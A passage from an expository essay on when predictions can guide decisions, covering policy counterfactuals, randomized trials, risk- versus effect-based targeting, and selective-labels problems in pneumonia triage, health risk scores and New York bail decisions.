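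In practice, a policy lasts for many quarters, and matching any possible path of interest rates over 20 quarters would take 20 distinct kinds of surprise. McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of Federal Reserve surprises, one mostly brief and the other more gradual, and chose the mixture that came closest to the rule they wanted. For a shock to the cost of investment goods, this worked fairly well for several rules, partly because the shock fades quickly. It failed for a policy of holding the interest rate fixed, because the rate still fell substantially in the best mixture.

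McKay and Wolf show that the effects of surprises are sufficient, but estimating those effects involves all the problems described above. If the estimates contained the price puzzle, a central bank following the method would cut rates to bring inflation down.

Two extensions reduce what a researcher must know. Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters use the same kind of estimates to test whether a single policy decision was the best available, which requires weaker assumptions than predicting the effects of a new rule. In *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* (2024), Tomás Caravello, McKay and Wolf start from ordinary VAR forecasts, so they don't need to identify the shocks that hit the economy. They then use structural models to fill in the effects of policy surprises that lack direct evidence, so their method still relies partly on theory.

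### When a difference between two forecasts is an effect

Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, ask a more general question. An analyst forecasts an outcome Y, h periods ahead, from everything on record, first supposing that the government takes action a and then that it takes action a′. When is the difference

E[Y(t+h) | records, A(t) = a] − E[Y(t+h) | records, A(t) = a′]

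the average effect of choosing a instead of a′? It is, they prove, if the action is as good as random given the records. That is, among occasions with identical records, the choice must be unrelated to how things would have turned out under either action. Linearity is not necessary.

In the price puzzle example, the condition holds if the records include the price pressure s, and the difference between the forecasts then equals the true effect, −0.5. Without s, the condition fails and the difference is 0.3. The condition is an identifying assumption, and accurate forecasts do not confirm it.

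They also assume that today's outcomes can depend on past actions but not on future ones, so a policy announced in advance has to count as an action on the day of the announcement. The effect they define includes the government's later responses, and the way it responds must stay the same, so their result can guide one decision under an existing rule. Decisions must also vary even when the records are the same. If a bank's records fully determined its decisions, there would be no different decisions to compare under the same conditions.

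### Lotteries and accidents that resemble them

A lottery satisfies Carlson and Shephard's condition by design, which is why many economists who study schools, jobs and health prefer trials to models. In 1983 the econometrician Edward Leamer complained that hardly anyone took anyone else's data analysis seriously. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, argue that data analysis has improved greatly since then, mainly because researchers now focus on finding a fair comparison instead of a more elaborate equation.

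Class size is one of the main examples used to support this view. Schools often put weaker pupils in smaller classes, so a simple comparison can make small classes look useless. In the 1980s Tennessee assigned about 11,600 young pupils by lottery to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. Those in small classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and researchers could measure this effect without explaining why it occurred.

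Sometimes an administrative rule treats similar people differently, much as a lottery would. Israeli schools may not have more than 40 pupils in a class, so a school with 40 pupils in a year group has one class of 40, while a school with 41 has two of about 20. The families in the two schools are probably much alike. Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy used this rule in 1999 and found that smaller classes raised the scores of ten- and eleven-year-olds.

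Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, think economists expect too much of results from randomized trials. In any one trial, especially a small one, random assignment can by chance leave the groups different in some important way. Their more serious objection is that a trial measures an average effect on the people who took part, and that effect usually depends on other conditions that happened to hold there. Without knowing which conditions matter, a government cannot tell whether they will hold elsewhere.

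The average effect is easy to adjust for a different mix of pupils. In a school where 60% of pupils struggle, tutoring's effects of 20 points for struggling pupils and 5 for others would average 14 points instead of 8. But this calculation assumes that both effects would be the same in that school, and the trial provides no evidence on this.

Later research on class size supports Deaton and Cartwright. In 1996 California began paying schools to shrink classes in the early grades, and it needed thousands more teachers as a result. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that smaller classes raised scores there, but that inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset part of the gain, especially in schools with many poor pupils. In Israel, Angrist, Lavy and two colleagues re-examined the 40-pupil rule with data from 2002 to 2011 and this time found no effect. They could only suggest reasons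 for the change.

Angrist and Pischke had anticipated the objection. They argue that every estimate comes from a particular time and place, and that putting a general model around it does not make the data more representative. They recommend more studies in more settings. This works well for class size, which varies among schools everywhere, but it does not help a government considering a policy that no one has tried.

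### A subsidy for Mexican schoolchildren

In 1997 Mexico began a programme called Progresa, which paid poor rural mothers if their children attended school regularly. Its evaluators randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to receive the money first and the other 186 to receive it later. The comparison showed that the payments increased attendance, mostly after primary school, but it could not show what a different schedule of payments would do.

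*Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) built a structural model to predict the subsidy's effects and used the trial to check it. The model was estimated only from families who had not yet received any money. This was possible because their children could earn wages, and wages differed.

Suppose a family has 1,000 pesos a month and a child who could earn 300. With a subsidy of 100 for attending school, the family has 1,100 if the child studies and 1,300 if the child works. A family without a subsidy that has 1,100 pesos and a child who could earn 200 faces the same choice. If the families are otherwise alike, the second family's behaviour shows what the first would do with the subsidy. This comparison leaves out parts of the full model, in which parents also look years ahead and decide how many children to have.

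The model's predictions for the subsidy came close to the effects the trial had measured. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare subsidy schedules that Mexico had not tried. Nearly all children already attended the early grades, so paying for those years changed little. Moving the money to the later grades would produce more schooling at about the same cost.

This is a much harder test than forecasting held-out data, because the model had to predict the effect of an intervention that was missing from its data. But it was a single test, in the same villages that had supplied the data. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) used the trial's results to estimate their own model and found that a peso of subsidy raised attendance more than cutting the child's wage by a peso. If so, wages alone are an imperfect guide to the effect of subsidies, and a model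 estimated without the trial would miss some of that effect. Like Todd and Wolpin, they still recommended paying less for primary school and more for secondary.

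## Do the people at highest risk benefit most from help?

A programme can waste money on people who would do well without it, as Mexico's payments for the early grades did, or on people it cannot help. Schools, hospitals and social services with too few places commonly give them to the people at highest baseline risk, meaning the chance of a bad outcome without help. Early warning systems in schools, for example, flag the pupils most likely to drop out. Giving those pupils priority makes sense if they also gain most from help, but a forecast of who will drop out cannot show whether they do.

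### Two rules for 100 places

Let Y be 1 if a pupil drops out and 0 if not, with Y(1) and Y(0) the outcomes with and without the programme, and let X be everything the school knows about the pupil. Risk-based targeting gives a pupil a place if

E[Y(0) | X] > t

Effect-based targeting gives a pupil a place if

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

The left side of the effect-based rule is how much the programme is expected to lower the pupil's chance of dropping out. It is the causal effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], with the sign reversed because dropping out is bad. Under either rule, the school sets the threshold t so that it chooses as many pupils as it has places.

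Suppose a programme to prevent dropout has 100 places. The 100 pupils at highest risk drop out at a rate of 80%, and the programme cuts that to 78%. The next 100 drop out at a rate of 40%, and the programme cuts that to 20%.

| Who gets the places | Dropouts among the riskiest 100 | Dropouts among the next 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| The riskiest 100 | 78 | 40 | 118 |
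| The next 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Risk-based targeting prevents 2 dropouts and effect-based targeting prevents 20. The forecast in this example is already perfectly accurate, so improving the forecasting algorithm would not change which 100 pupils risk-based targeting selects.

However the school allocates places, the number of dropouts equals the number there would be without the programme, minus the benefits to the pupils who get places. The number without the programme is the same whoever gets places, so the school does best by choosing the pupils who would benefit most. A risk forecast estimates only the number without the programme.

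### Why risk and benefit might rise together

A treatment that cuts everybody's risk by the same proportion helps the people at highest risk most. If it halves risk, an 80% risk falls by 40 percentage points and a 10% risk by only 5. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to argue that benefit depends on baseline risk in many clinical situations. It cites a reanalysis of 32 large trials in which benefits differed substantially across levels of risk.

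But a treatment might instead halve everyone's odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The two possibilities sound alike, yet they favour different people:

| Risk without treatment | Benefit if treatment halves the risk | Benefit if treatment halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 40% | 20 points | 15 points |
| 60% | 30 points | 17.1 points |
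| 80% | 40 points | 13.3 points |
| 95% | 47.5 points | 4.5 points |

When the treatment halves the odds, people at about 59% risk gain most, and those at 95% gain little more than those at 5%.

The choice of equation can therefore determine who appears to benefit. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, assumes that a treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor unless the analyst adds a term that lets the effect vary. Philipona and colleagues fitted it without that term to a hypothetical treatment that halves everyone's risk. The model wrongly predicted that people at medium risk would gain most and that those at high risk would gain very little.

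### What trials have found

Analysts can use data from a single lottery to test many targeting rules afterwards. Suppose a school used a lottery to choose half its pupils for help, and wants to know what would have happened if it had helped the higher-risk half instead. An analyst can average the outcomes of the higher-risk pupils who won and the lower-risk pupils who lost. Because chance decided who won, this average estimates the result of applying the rule to the whole school. As with a forecast, analysts need to test the rule on data they did not use to build it.

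Companies often offer discounts to the customers most likely to leave, so they have tested risk-based targeting this way. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, combined machine learning with two field experiments, one at a mobile phone company and one at a membership organisation (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*). In simulations on both datasets, the companies kept more customers by targeting those the offer was most likely to persuade than by targeting those most likely to leave. The share of customers who left was 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, and contacting likely leavers sometimes made more of them leave.

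Even a good offer can backfire. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza and two colleagues describe an experiment in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to cheaper plans. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of customers the company had not contacted. Perhaps the advice prompted customers to reconsider the contract altogether.

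We can't learn much about people who lose their jobs from customers who cancel phone contracts, but American unemployment services provide some similar evidence. States estimate how long each new claimant will stay on benefits and require those with the longest forecasts to attend job-search and training services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Black and others, who built a better forecasting model than other states had used and scored claimants from 1 to 20. How long claimants were expected to stay on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. For cash transfers, Haushofer and others (2022) compared the usual practice of paying the most deprived households with paying those who would benefit most.

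The most detailed evidence comes from *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024). They analysed two trials of texts and emails that urged students to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The trials covered more than 53,000 students at New York community colleges. In 2017, a randomly chosen half of 25,167 students received the reminders, and 43% of those reminded applied by the June deadline, compared with 37% of the others. Athey and colleagues then asked how much of the benefit the colleges would have kept if they had reminded only half of the students, chosen in various ways.

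| Who gets the reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated from the baseline forecast | About 75% |

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides people into groups whose responses differ as much as possible, then averages the results. The simpler method in the last row forecasts each student's chance of applying without reminders and assumes that reminders multiply everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. Under this assumption, reminders have the largest effect on students with a middling chance of applying, so the colleges would contact those students first.

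Starting with the students least likely to apply worked worse than choosing students at random, which is all Athey and colleagues mean when they call it "detrimental". Applications still rose from 36.5% to about 38.5% under this rule, and there was no sign that the reminders put anyone off. Many of the students least likely to apply had probably left college during the year, and reminders had less effect on students who had left. A text message can prompt a student who means to apply and keeps putting it off, but it does little for one who has given up on college. Stronger help, such as an adviser who fills in the form with the student, might have the largest effect on the students least likely to apply.

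Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined whether people at higher baseline risk gained more in five trials. These tested grants to very poor Indian families, American job training, liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk appeared to gain more, but gains from job training were essentially the same at all levels of risk. The estimates were very uncertain in all five trials, and benefits varied a great deal among people at the same level of risk.

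Risk-based targeting tended to do better than random choice in these trials, though never by more than the margin of error. Effect-based targeting clearly did better than risk-based targeting only in the Tennessee trial. Sharma and Wilder then simulated very good effect estimates by ranking people partly on their later outcomes. With this advantage, effect-based targeting did better in all five trials.

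That simulation probably exaggerates what better data could achieve, because a pupil in a small class who happened to have a good day in the exam would count as someone the small class helped. Even if small classes helped every pupil equally, a ranking built on such results would appear to show that some gained more than others. The simulation makes it plausible that targeting by effect could achieve a good deal more than it does today, but it can't show how much more.

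### Risks are easier to learn than effects

Sharma and Wilder's results also help explain why risk-based targeting remains popular. Officials can estimate baseline risk from records that predate a programme, but they usually need a large trial to estimate who benefits.

Suppose a programme cuts dropout from 80% to 75% among a school's riskiest pupils and from 40% to 30% among the next group. The school tries it on 100 pupils from each group, with half of each group chosen by lottery. The programme helps the second group more, by 5 points, but the standard error of the estimated difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 12.6 points. About one trial in three would wrongly show the riskiest pupils benefiting more. The school would need about 5,000 pupils in total for the difference to be twice its standard error. The groups' baseline risks differ by 40 points, so past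 records of 100 pupils from each group would almost always show which group is at higher risk.

A compromise is to summarize everything known about a person in a forecast of their risk, then use the trial to learn how benefit varies with that risk. Philipona and colleagues compared this compromise in simulations with a fuller model that lets each characteristic change the effect separately. With 50 characteristics, the fuller model has about 100 numbers to estimate and the compromise about half as many. The compromise estimated individual benefits more accurately in most simulated trials of 500 people, and somewhat less often in trials of 2,000. With 5,000, the fuller model was better in about half of the scenarios and the compromise in about a quarter. Most clinical trials have fewer than 500 participants.

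This method differs from risk-based targeting because the trial shows whether people at high, medium or low risk gain most. Athey and colleagues' most successful rule was of the same type, and it also did better than the causal forest, even though they had data on more than 20,000 students.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, offer a stronger defence of forecasts. A company deciding whether to send someone an advertisement needs to know only whether the effect is large enough to cover the cost. Suppose the advertisement is worth sending if it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1 point, and the true increase is 2 points. A small experiment gives estimates that are right on average but have a standard error of 2 points. About 31% of the time, the estimate will fall below 1 point and the company will wrongly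 decide not to send the advertisement. A much larger set of ordinary sales records might give estimates that centre on 1.5 points because of confounding, but with a standard error of only 0.25 points, they would lead to the same mistake only about 2% of the time.

By the same reasoning, a forecast that contains no information about effects can be the better choice. Fernández-Loría and Provost used data on nearly 14 million internet users, 85% of whom were chosen at random to see an advertisement. One model estimated the advertisement's effect on each user. The other predicted who would buy without seeing it, using data only from the 15% who had not. When they ranked the remaining users by each model, the forecast did at least as well as the effect model at every level of advertising spending.

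This is good evidence that a forecast can be a useful stand-in for an estimate of the effect, but the company was targeting the people *most* likely to buy. A school that helps the pupils least likely to succeed does the reverse. In the financial aid trials, too, the same forecast worked well when it was used to contact the likeliest applicants first and badly when it was used to contact the least likely first. Which end of the ranking to start from depends on how the effect varies with risk. Athey and colleagues point out that either choice might have seemed reasonable before the experiment.

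In the abstract of a talk summarising the work on the five trials, Wilder calls risk "at best a noisy proxy" for effects. He proposes that public services give most of their places to high-risk people while assigning enough by lottery to measure who benefits. In tests on data from social services in Pittsburgh, such designs allowed effects to be estimated at close to the best possible rate, with only a modest loss in help for those at high risk.

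### Helping the worst-off for its own sake

A school may want to help the pupils in the worst position even if others would gain more. In the example with 100 places, helping the riskiest pupils prevents 2 dropouts, compared with 20 for the next group. Choosing the riskiest is therefore worthwhile only if the school values preventing one dropout among them more than preventing ten in the next group.

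Sharma and Wilder estimated how strong such a preference would have to be in the five trials by increasing the weight on people at higher risk until risk-based targeting came out ahead. Where effect-based targeting worked at all, someone at the 75th percentile of risk usually had to be weighted at least four and a half times as heavily as someone at the 25th. But in the trials of grants to poor families and of sore throats, risk-based targeting did at least as well without any extra weight when the effects were estimated from the data a real programme would have.

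With these weights, help still counts only by how much it improves the outcome. Some people think a service should give its places to the neediest regardless of how much it helps them, and Sharma and Wilder accept that targeting by vulnerability may be right on that view. But a forecast of one outcome is an imperfect measure of need. A claimant who will probably be out of work for a long time may be close to losing their home, or may have a partner with a good salary. A service that cares most about its worst-off clients also has a reason to look for a different programme if the present one barely helps them.

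The moral argument weakens when the "help" is also a burden. Cook County, which includes Chicago, for a time used a chart that recommended supervised release, including electronic monitoring, for defendants whose forecast risk was high. In estimates reported by Liu and colleagues, supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, which favours the county's rule. But the estimated effects were also larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants at the same level of risk. A rule based only on risk may therefore place some people under close monitoring for little benefit. Liu and colleagues argue that officials who think high-risk people deserve more scrutiny should defend this on moral grounds, not on grounds of efficiency.

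### When one action helps everyone

Some kinds of help make the choice between the two rules unnecessary. If a programme prevented every dropout among those who took part, Y(1) would be 0 for every pupil and

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] = E[Y(0) | X]

The benefit would equal the risk, so both rules would choose the same pupils. This is why a forecast of crime is enough in the bail example.

Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a theorem in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*. In their model, each person has several yes-or-no circumstances that together determine a yes-or-no outcome. A planner can change one circumstance for each person, at a cost c, measured as a fraction of what a good outcome is worth. Before acting, the planner can learn one yes-or-no fact about each person. An action is "sufficient" if it produces a good outcome whatever the person's other circumstances.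 They prove that a perfect forecast of the outcome is the most useful fact to learn if a sufficient action exists, but that some other fact is more useful if none exists.

One of their examples is a college that wants its first-year students to return. In a simplified version with 1,600 students, each returns only if they have enough money and know the maths they need. Financial aid fixes the money problem and tutoring fixes the maths problem. A quarter of the students lack money and a quarter lack maths, independently of each other, so 900 lack neither, 300 lack only money, 300 lack only maths and 100 lack both. Giving a student either kind of help costs 0.3 of the value of keeping a student.

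| What the college knows | Errors in forecasting who returns | Best action | Students kept | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | 0 | Tutor all 700 leavers | 300 | 90 |
| Who lacks money | 300 | Give aid to those 400 | 300 | 180 |
| Who lacks only maths | 400 | Tutor those 300 | 300 | 210 |

The ranking by usefulness is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. A college that knows exactly who will leave, but not why, tutors 400 students whom tutoring cannot keep. Doctors face a similar problem with a cough, which has many possible causes. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is much more useful because it indicates a particular treatment, but it would forecast illness in general poorly because few sick people have it.

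The proof uses the same arithmetic. Let r be the share of people who will have a bad outcome, a the share whom the best single action would save, and c the cost of giving one person the action. The value of a good outcome is set at 1, and c must be between 0 and 1. A planner with a perfect forecast gives the action to everyone who will have a bad outcome, gaining a − rc, or does nothing if that is negative. A planner who knows exactly whom the action would save gains at least a(1 − c). If the action would not save everyone who needs it, a is smaller than r, so the second planner gains more. If it would save them all, a equals r and the forecast yields r(1 − c). No other information could yield more, because each person saved adds at most 1 − c.

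Adding other facts to the forecast usually does not solve the problem. The planner would do better to replace the forecast with a different fact, unless the forecast is redundant or some action is sufficient in every group where the planner would act on the forecast. The college example would be an exception if nobody lacked both money and maths. Every leaver would then need exactly one kind of help, so it would be enough for the college to know who will leave and who lacks only maths.

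In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues say that a forecast is adequate for targeting if and only if a sufficient action exists. But the theorem compares the forecast with the best fact the planner could learn, and a real school may be unable to learn it. Suppose a programme prevents half of all dropouts at every level of risk. No action is sufficient, because the programme fails for half of the pupils who would otherwise drop out, and a school that knew in advance which pupils the programme would help could do better. But if nothing on record distinguishes those pupils, the riskiest pupils still have the largest expected benefit, and the school should choose them. Risk-based targeting needs expected benefit to rise with risk, which is a weaker condition than a sufficient action but still a claim about effects.

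The theorem's condition may nearly hold for some intensive programmes. Researchers at the California Policy Lab and the University of Chicago have used records from several public services in Los Angeles County to forecast who will become homeless, so that the county can offer those people cash. If the money almost always keeps people housed, the county needs only the forecast to choose recipients, but a trial would have to test whether it does.

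## Can data produced by past decisions show what a new decision needs?

Finding out whether cash keeps people housed would take a trial, but most public services have to work with data they already hold, such as hospital files, court records and insurance claims. These show what happened to people under the decisions made at the time. A model trained on these records can forecast outcomes accurately, even on held-out data, and still mislead an official who is about to decide differently.

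### Why asthma looked protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which were hard to inspect. Another method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

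Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Outside hospital, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the forecast to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 6% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% if they don't. If 95% of them get it, the death rate in the records is

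0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.7%

About 11% of all patients died, so asthma appears protective. But a hospital deciding whether to send someone home needs the 20% figure, the risk without hospital care, just as the head teacher choosing pupils for tutoring needed the risk without a tutor.

The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead because they could see the weight it put on asthma and change it. Logistic regression was much less accurate on one dataset, where it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the neural network.

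Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the patients, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. A doctor can delete the asthma term, but that only makes asthma neutral, which is still too optimistic for a patient the hospital is about to send home. The doctor can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the records contain little evidence about by how much, so the doctor has to rely on medical knowledge.

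In a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana pointed out that the unedited model is good for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many of its customers will die under the care they actually get, so whether the model needs repair depends on the decision it is used for.

### Measuring illness by its cost

Many American health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. They choose these patients with commercial risk scores, which by industry estimates are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score. They note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The doubts about risk and benefit discussed above apply to this assumption, but even if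 it is true, someone has to decide what counts as need. The score's developers chose future health care costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

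Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. An accurate forecast of costs will therefore rank some sick people with poor access to care below healthier people with good access.

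The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Forecasting the number of chronic illnesses would be an improvement, but people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. The researchers also used laboratory results, which are more objective but exist only for people whom somebody decided to test. In the pneumonia data, patients without a result for a common kidney test had a lower risk of dying, probably because doctors skip the test when a patient looks healthy. Similarly, arrests are a flawed measure of crime because they depend partly on where the police look.

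### Outcomes that nobody could observe

When a court jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date if released. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels, because past decisions determined whose outcomes, or labels, are on record.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, use gang tattoos to illustrate how past decisions can distort a forecast. Suppose that 30 of every 100 young defendants have such a tattoo, that 60% of these would miss court if released, and that only 10% of the other 70 would. Judges see the tattoos and always jail those defendants, but tattoos do not appear in the records. Because the records contain outcomes only for defendants without tattoos, an algorithm trained on them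 would put every young defendant's risk at 10%. A court that released all 100 on that advice would expect 10 to miss court, but 25 would. Testing the algorithm on held-out records would not reveal the error because those records lack the same outcomes.

Retraining a model on the cases it accepted can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the deployed model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well. Retraining then pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no failures that would lower it. The paper proves that this kind of retraining can end arbitrarily far from the right model.

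### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) is the most thorough attempt to deal with selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant before trial. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check. In the remaining cases, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only this risk, so "crime" in the study's main New York results means missing court.

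The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record but not their race. In a held-out sample of released defendants, it rated one who missed court as higher risk than one who did not about 71% of the time. This figure does not show whether the algorithm could improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well the judges rank defendants. Even a weak algorithm would help if they released people at random, but a very accurate one would not if they already ranked defendants correctly.

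The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and the police rearrested 62.7%. But this doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they might have thought jail so harmful that they reserved it for people at even higher risk.

To separate the two explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. If both rank defendants by risk, the strict judge should jail the riskiest of the people the lenient judge releases. This comparison is fair only if both judges hear similar cases. In New York, the judge who hears a case is mostly whoever is working that day, so the researchers compared judges sitting in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. They found no sign that lenient judges heard different kinds of cases. The most lenient fifth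 of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 60.6%.

The method starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, all of whose outcomes are on record. The researchers simulated jailing more of these defendants, riskiest first, until the release rate matched that of a stricter fifth of judges. They could then count the remaining missed court dates, since a defendant in jail cannot miss court. Because the judges had similar caseloads, the researchers could compare this count with the actual number of missed court dates under the stricter judges.

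| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed (points) | Fall in crime, judges' choices | Fall in crime, same number jailed by predicted risk | Extra jailing the algorithm needs to match the judges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

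The second fifth of judges could have chosen all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The judges were therefore misranking defendants as well as setting different standards.

The algorithm needed only a large set of records. To learn whether its forecasts would improve decisions, the researchers also had to know what would have happened to similar defendants under a stricter policy, which is a causal question. They could answer it because courts assign judges almost at random. Economists have used Israel's limit on class sizes in a similar way to measure the effect of smaller classes.

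The gains might still have come from the lenient judges rather than the algorithm. Perhaps these judges were unusually good at spotting signs of danger that the records omit, such as a defendant's manner, and had already jailed the riskiest defendants. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by the lenient judges and applied it to defendants released by stricter ones. If the lenient judges had been better at screening, the model's risk forecasts would have been too low, but they were about right.

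Information that judges saw in court but that the records left out may even have made their decisions worse, on average. The researchers trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Jailing the people it predicted judges would jail, at the same rate as the second fifth of judges, would have cut crime by 13.4%, compared with the 9.9% those judges achieved.

### What the bail study leaves open

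The study's most widely quoted figures are less secure because they come from a simulation that also releases people whom judges had jailed. In this simulation, the algorithm ranks all defendants and either cuts crime by about 25% with the same number in jail or cuts the number in jail by about 42% with no increase in crime. Nobody knows what the newly released defendants would have done, so the researchers assumed they would behave like released defendants with similar records. The same assumption fails in the tattoo example.

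The researchers also tried a very pessimistic assumption. At each level of predicted risk, they kept the ordinary forecast for the share of defendants that the most lenient judges released, and assumed that everyone released beyond that share would miss court. The working paper reports that the gains shrink to a 14.4% cut in crime or an 18.5% cut in jailing. The crime and jailing rates in the same table imply smaller cuts of about 7.5% and 11%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even the smaller figures favour the algorithm, but they are far below the original estimates of 25% and 42%.

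A simulation using records of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties produced an 18.8% cut in crime or a 24.5% cut in jailing. The records do not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison between strict and lenient judges, and the result depends on the same assumption about jailed defendants.

All the simulations assume that judges would always follow the algorithm. They also measure success mainly by one outcome, while judges may care about a defendant's job or children, which the records omit. The researchers partly answered this objection. They found that ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have cut rearrests by 11%, and that they could keep the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail from rising with almost no additional crime. But jail also harms people, for example by making it harder to find work later, and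 weighing that harm against a missed court date requires other causal research. The study also treats jail as the only way to prevent missed court dates, though some defendants might come if the court sent them a reminder.

### Forecasting risk under a stated action

Statisticians can train a model to forecast the risk under a particular action instead of the risk under whatever people decided in the past. Let A be the action and Y(a) the outcome under action a. The hospital wants E[Y(a) | X] with a set to "treated at home". If the decision was as good as random among patients with the same records X, then

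E[Y(a) | X] = E[Y | A = a, X]

and the analyst can learn the risk at home from the patients who were treated at home. This needs the same two assumptions as reading a policy's effect from the difference between two forecasts: records that capture every source of confounding, and past decisions that varied among patients with the same records. Statisticians call the second one overlap.

Past records may not show how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with asthma did not go to intensive care and 10 of them died. The estimated death rate without intensive care is 20%, but with so few patients the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Doctors may also have chosen those 50 because their cases looked mild, in which case 20% is too low for patients with asthma in general. If every patient with asthma had gone to intensive care,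 the records would contain no evidence about the alternative. Overlap, the presence of similar cases that were treated differently, is likely to be weakest where past decision-makers were most certain, and a wrong forecast would often do the most harm in those cases.

If both assumptions hold, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies exactly which combinations of accuracy and fairness to different groups algorithms can achieve. If judges act on information that the records omit, the method gives only a range for some measures. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers the harder case in which a hospital or court wants to test a model before using it on a population unlike the one that supplied the data. Its method also relies on recorded characteristics to account for which outcomes are missing.

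Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient with a severe brain injury, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests models that forecast neurological recovery. It measures their accuracy where the outcome is known, and for uncertain cases it compares them with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Using these guesses is better than ignoring the patients, but the experts probably learned from the same kind of incomplete experience, so a model could agree with them and still be wrong.

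### Ranges instead of single answers

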